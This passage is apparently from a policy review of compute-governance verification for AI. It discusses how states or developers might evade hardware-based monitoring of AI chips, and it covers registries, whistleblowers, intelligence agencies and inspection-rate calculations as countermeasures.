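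Aarne and Petrie identify two main ways a violator could get around the system. It could tamper with the devices, in the factory or after delivery, or build a cluster from chips that have no security processor. To detect factory tampering, they propose examining a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance when there are 100.

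How much undeclared computation matters depends on the rule being enforced. Secretly training a large model requires many compromised chips, but adapting or running a finished model in a forbidden way may take only a few. A single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model from the system, and someone could then run copies of it on unmonitored computers.

Aarne and Petrie propose finding chips that lack a security processor through a registry of factories, powerful chips and data centres, supported by intelligence agencies. They expect that malicious groups could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they think the system could govern the most powerful models anyway.

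Estimates of when such chips could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design a separate security processor in one to two years and fit it to existing chips over about another year, if they can locate those chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years for other specialised hardware and expect flexHEGs to take longer, because countries would first have to agree on a design. The shorter estimate depends on keeping the existing AI chips and adding a simple processor, but rival countries would still have to agree that neither the processor nor its enclosure has a hidden flaw.

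Aarne and Petrie discuss how countries could build a device without trusting one another's parts. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would be useless unless the other had a matching flaw. The processors could sit inside two enclosures, one within the other, each made by a different bloc.

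### Employees and intelligence agencies

People who build or operate a hidden cluster can reveal it even if none of its chips are in the registry. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, employee interviews and national intelligence work as three separate sources of evidence. All three can uncover hidden sites and undeclared jobs on known machines, and none requires new hardware.

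A developer could watch its employees and stop them from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer regularly send employees to a building the inspectors control. Because many employees would go, the developer could not tell which of them had reported something. Inspectors could also show employees parts of the developer's declaration. An engineer who knows nothing about a secret project might still notice that the declared number of chips is wrong.

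Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18%. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because people in the same organisation face the same pressures and threats. If AI systems took over more of the engineering, there would be fewer people to report a violation, although a secret data centre would still need builders, suppliers and maintenance staff.

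Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared computation without the developer's cooperation by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and checking for unusual electricity use. Satellite images and company accounts may supply further clues, but Baker and colleagues consider these too easy to evade on their own. A developer could hide a data centre underground or underwater, but this would take specialist contractors, which would create more possible witnesses. Other countries may find it hard to check an agency's claims, especially if the agency wants to protect its sources.

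### Better algorithms and smaller runs

All these methods work better against large projects than small ones, and the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. In Shavit's formula, the number of inspections needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run. If an owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations takes 771 inspections a year. If a better algorithm achieved the same result with a tenth of the operations, inspectors would need about 7,700. Faster chips have a similar effect, because a violator needs fewer of them.

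Shavit answers that the most worrying runs may be those near the frontier, which will probably remain large enough to detect. This is plausible for abilities no model has yet reached, but it does not help against a model that was at the frontier a few years earlier if that model is still dangerous and has become cheap to train.

Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. The 67-day run in the example would take about 18 years if a violator could hide only 164 H100s. But if algorithms became 100 times more efficient, those chips could train an equally capable model in 67 days.

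Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely at any fixed level of AI ability. They see its role as monitoring the newest systems so that governments can prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict AI chip production and perhaps experiments on more efficient algorithms, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.
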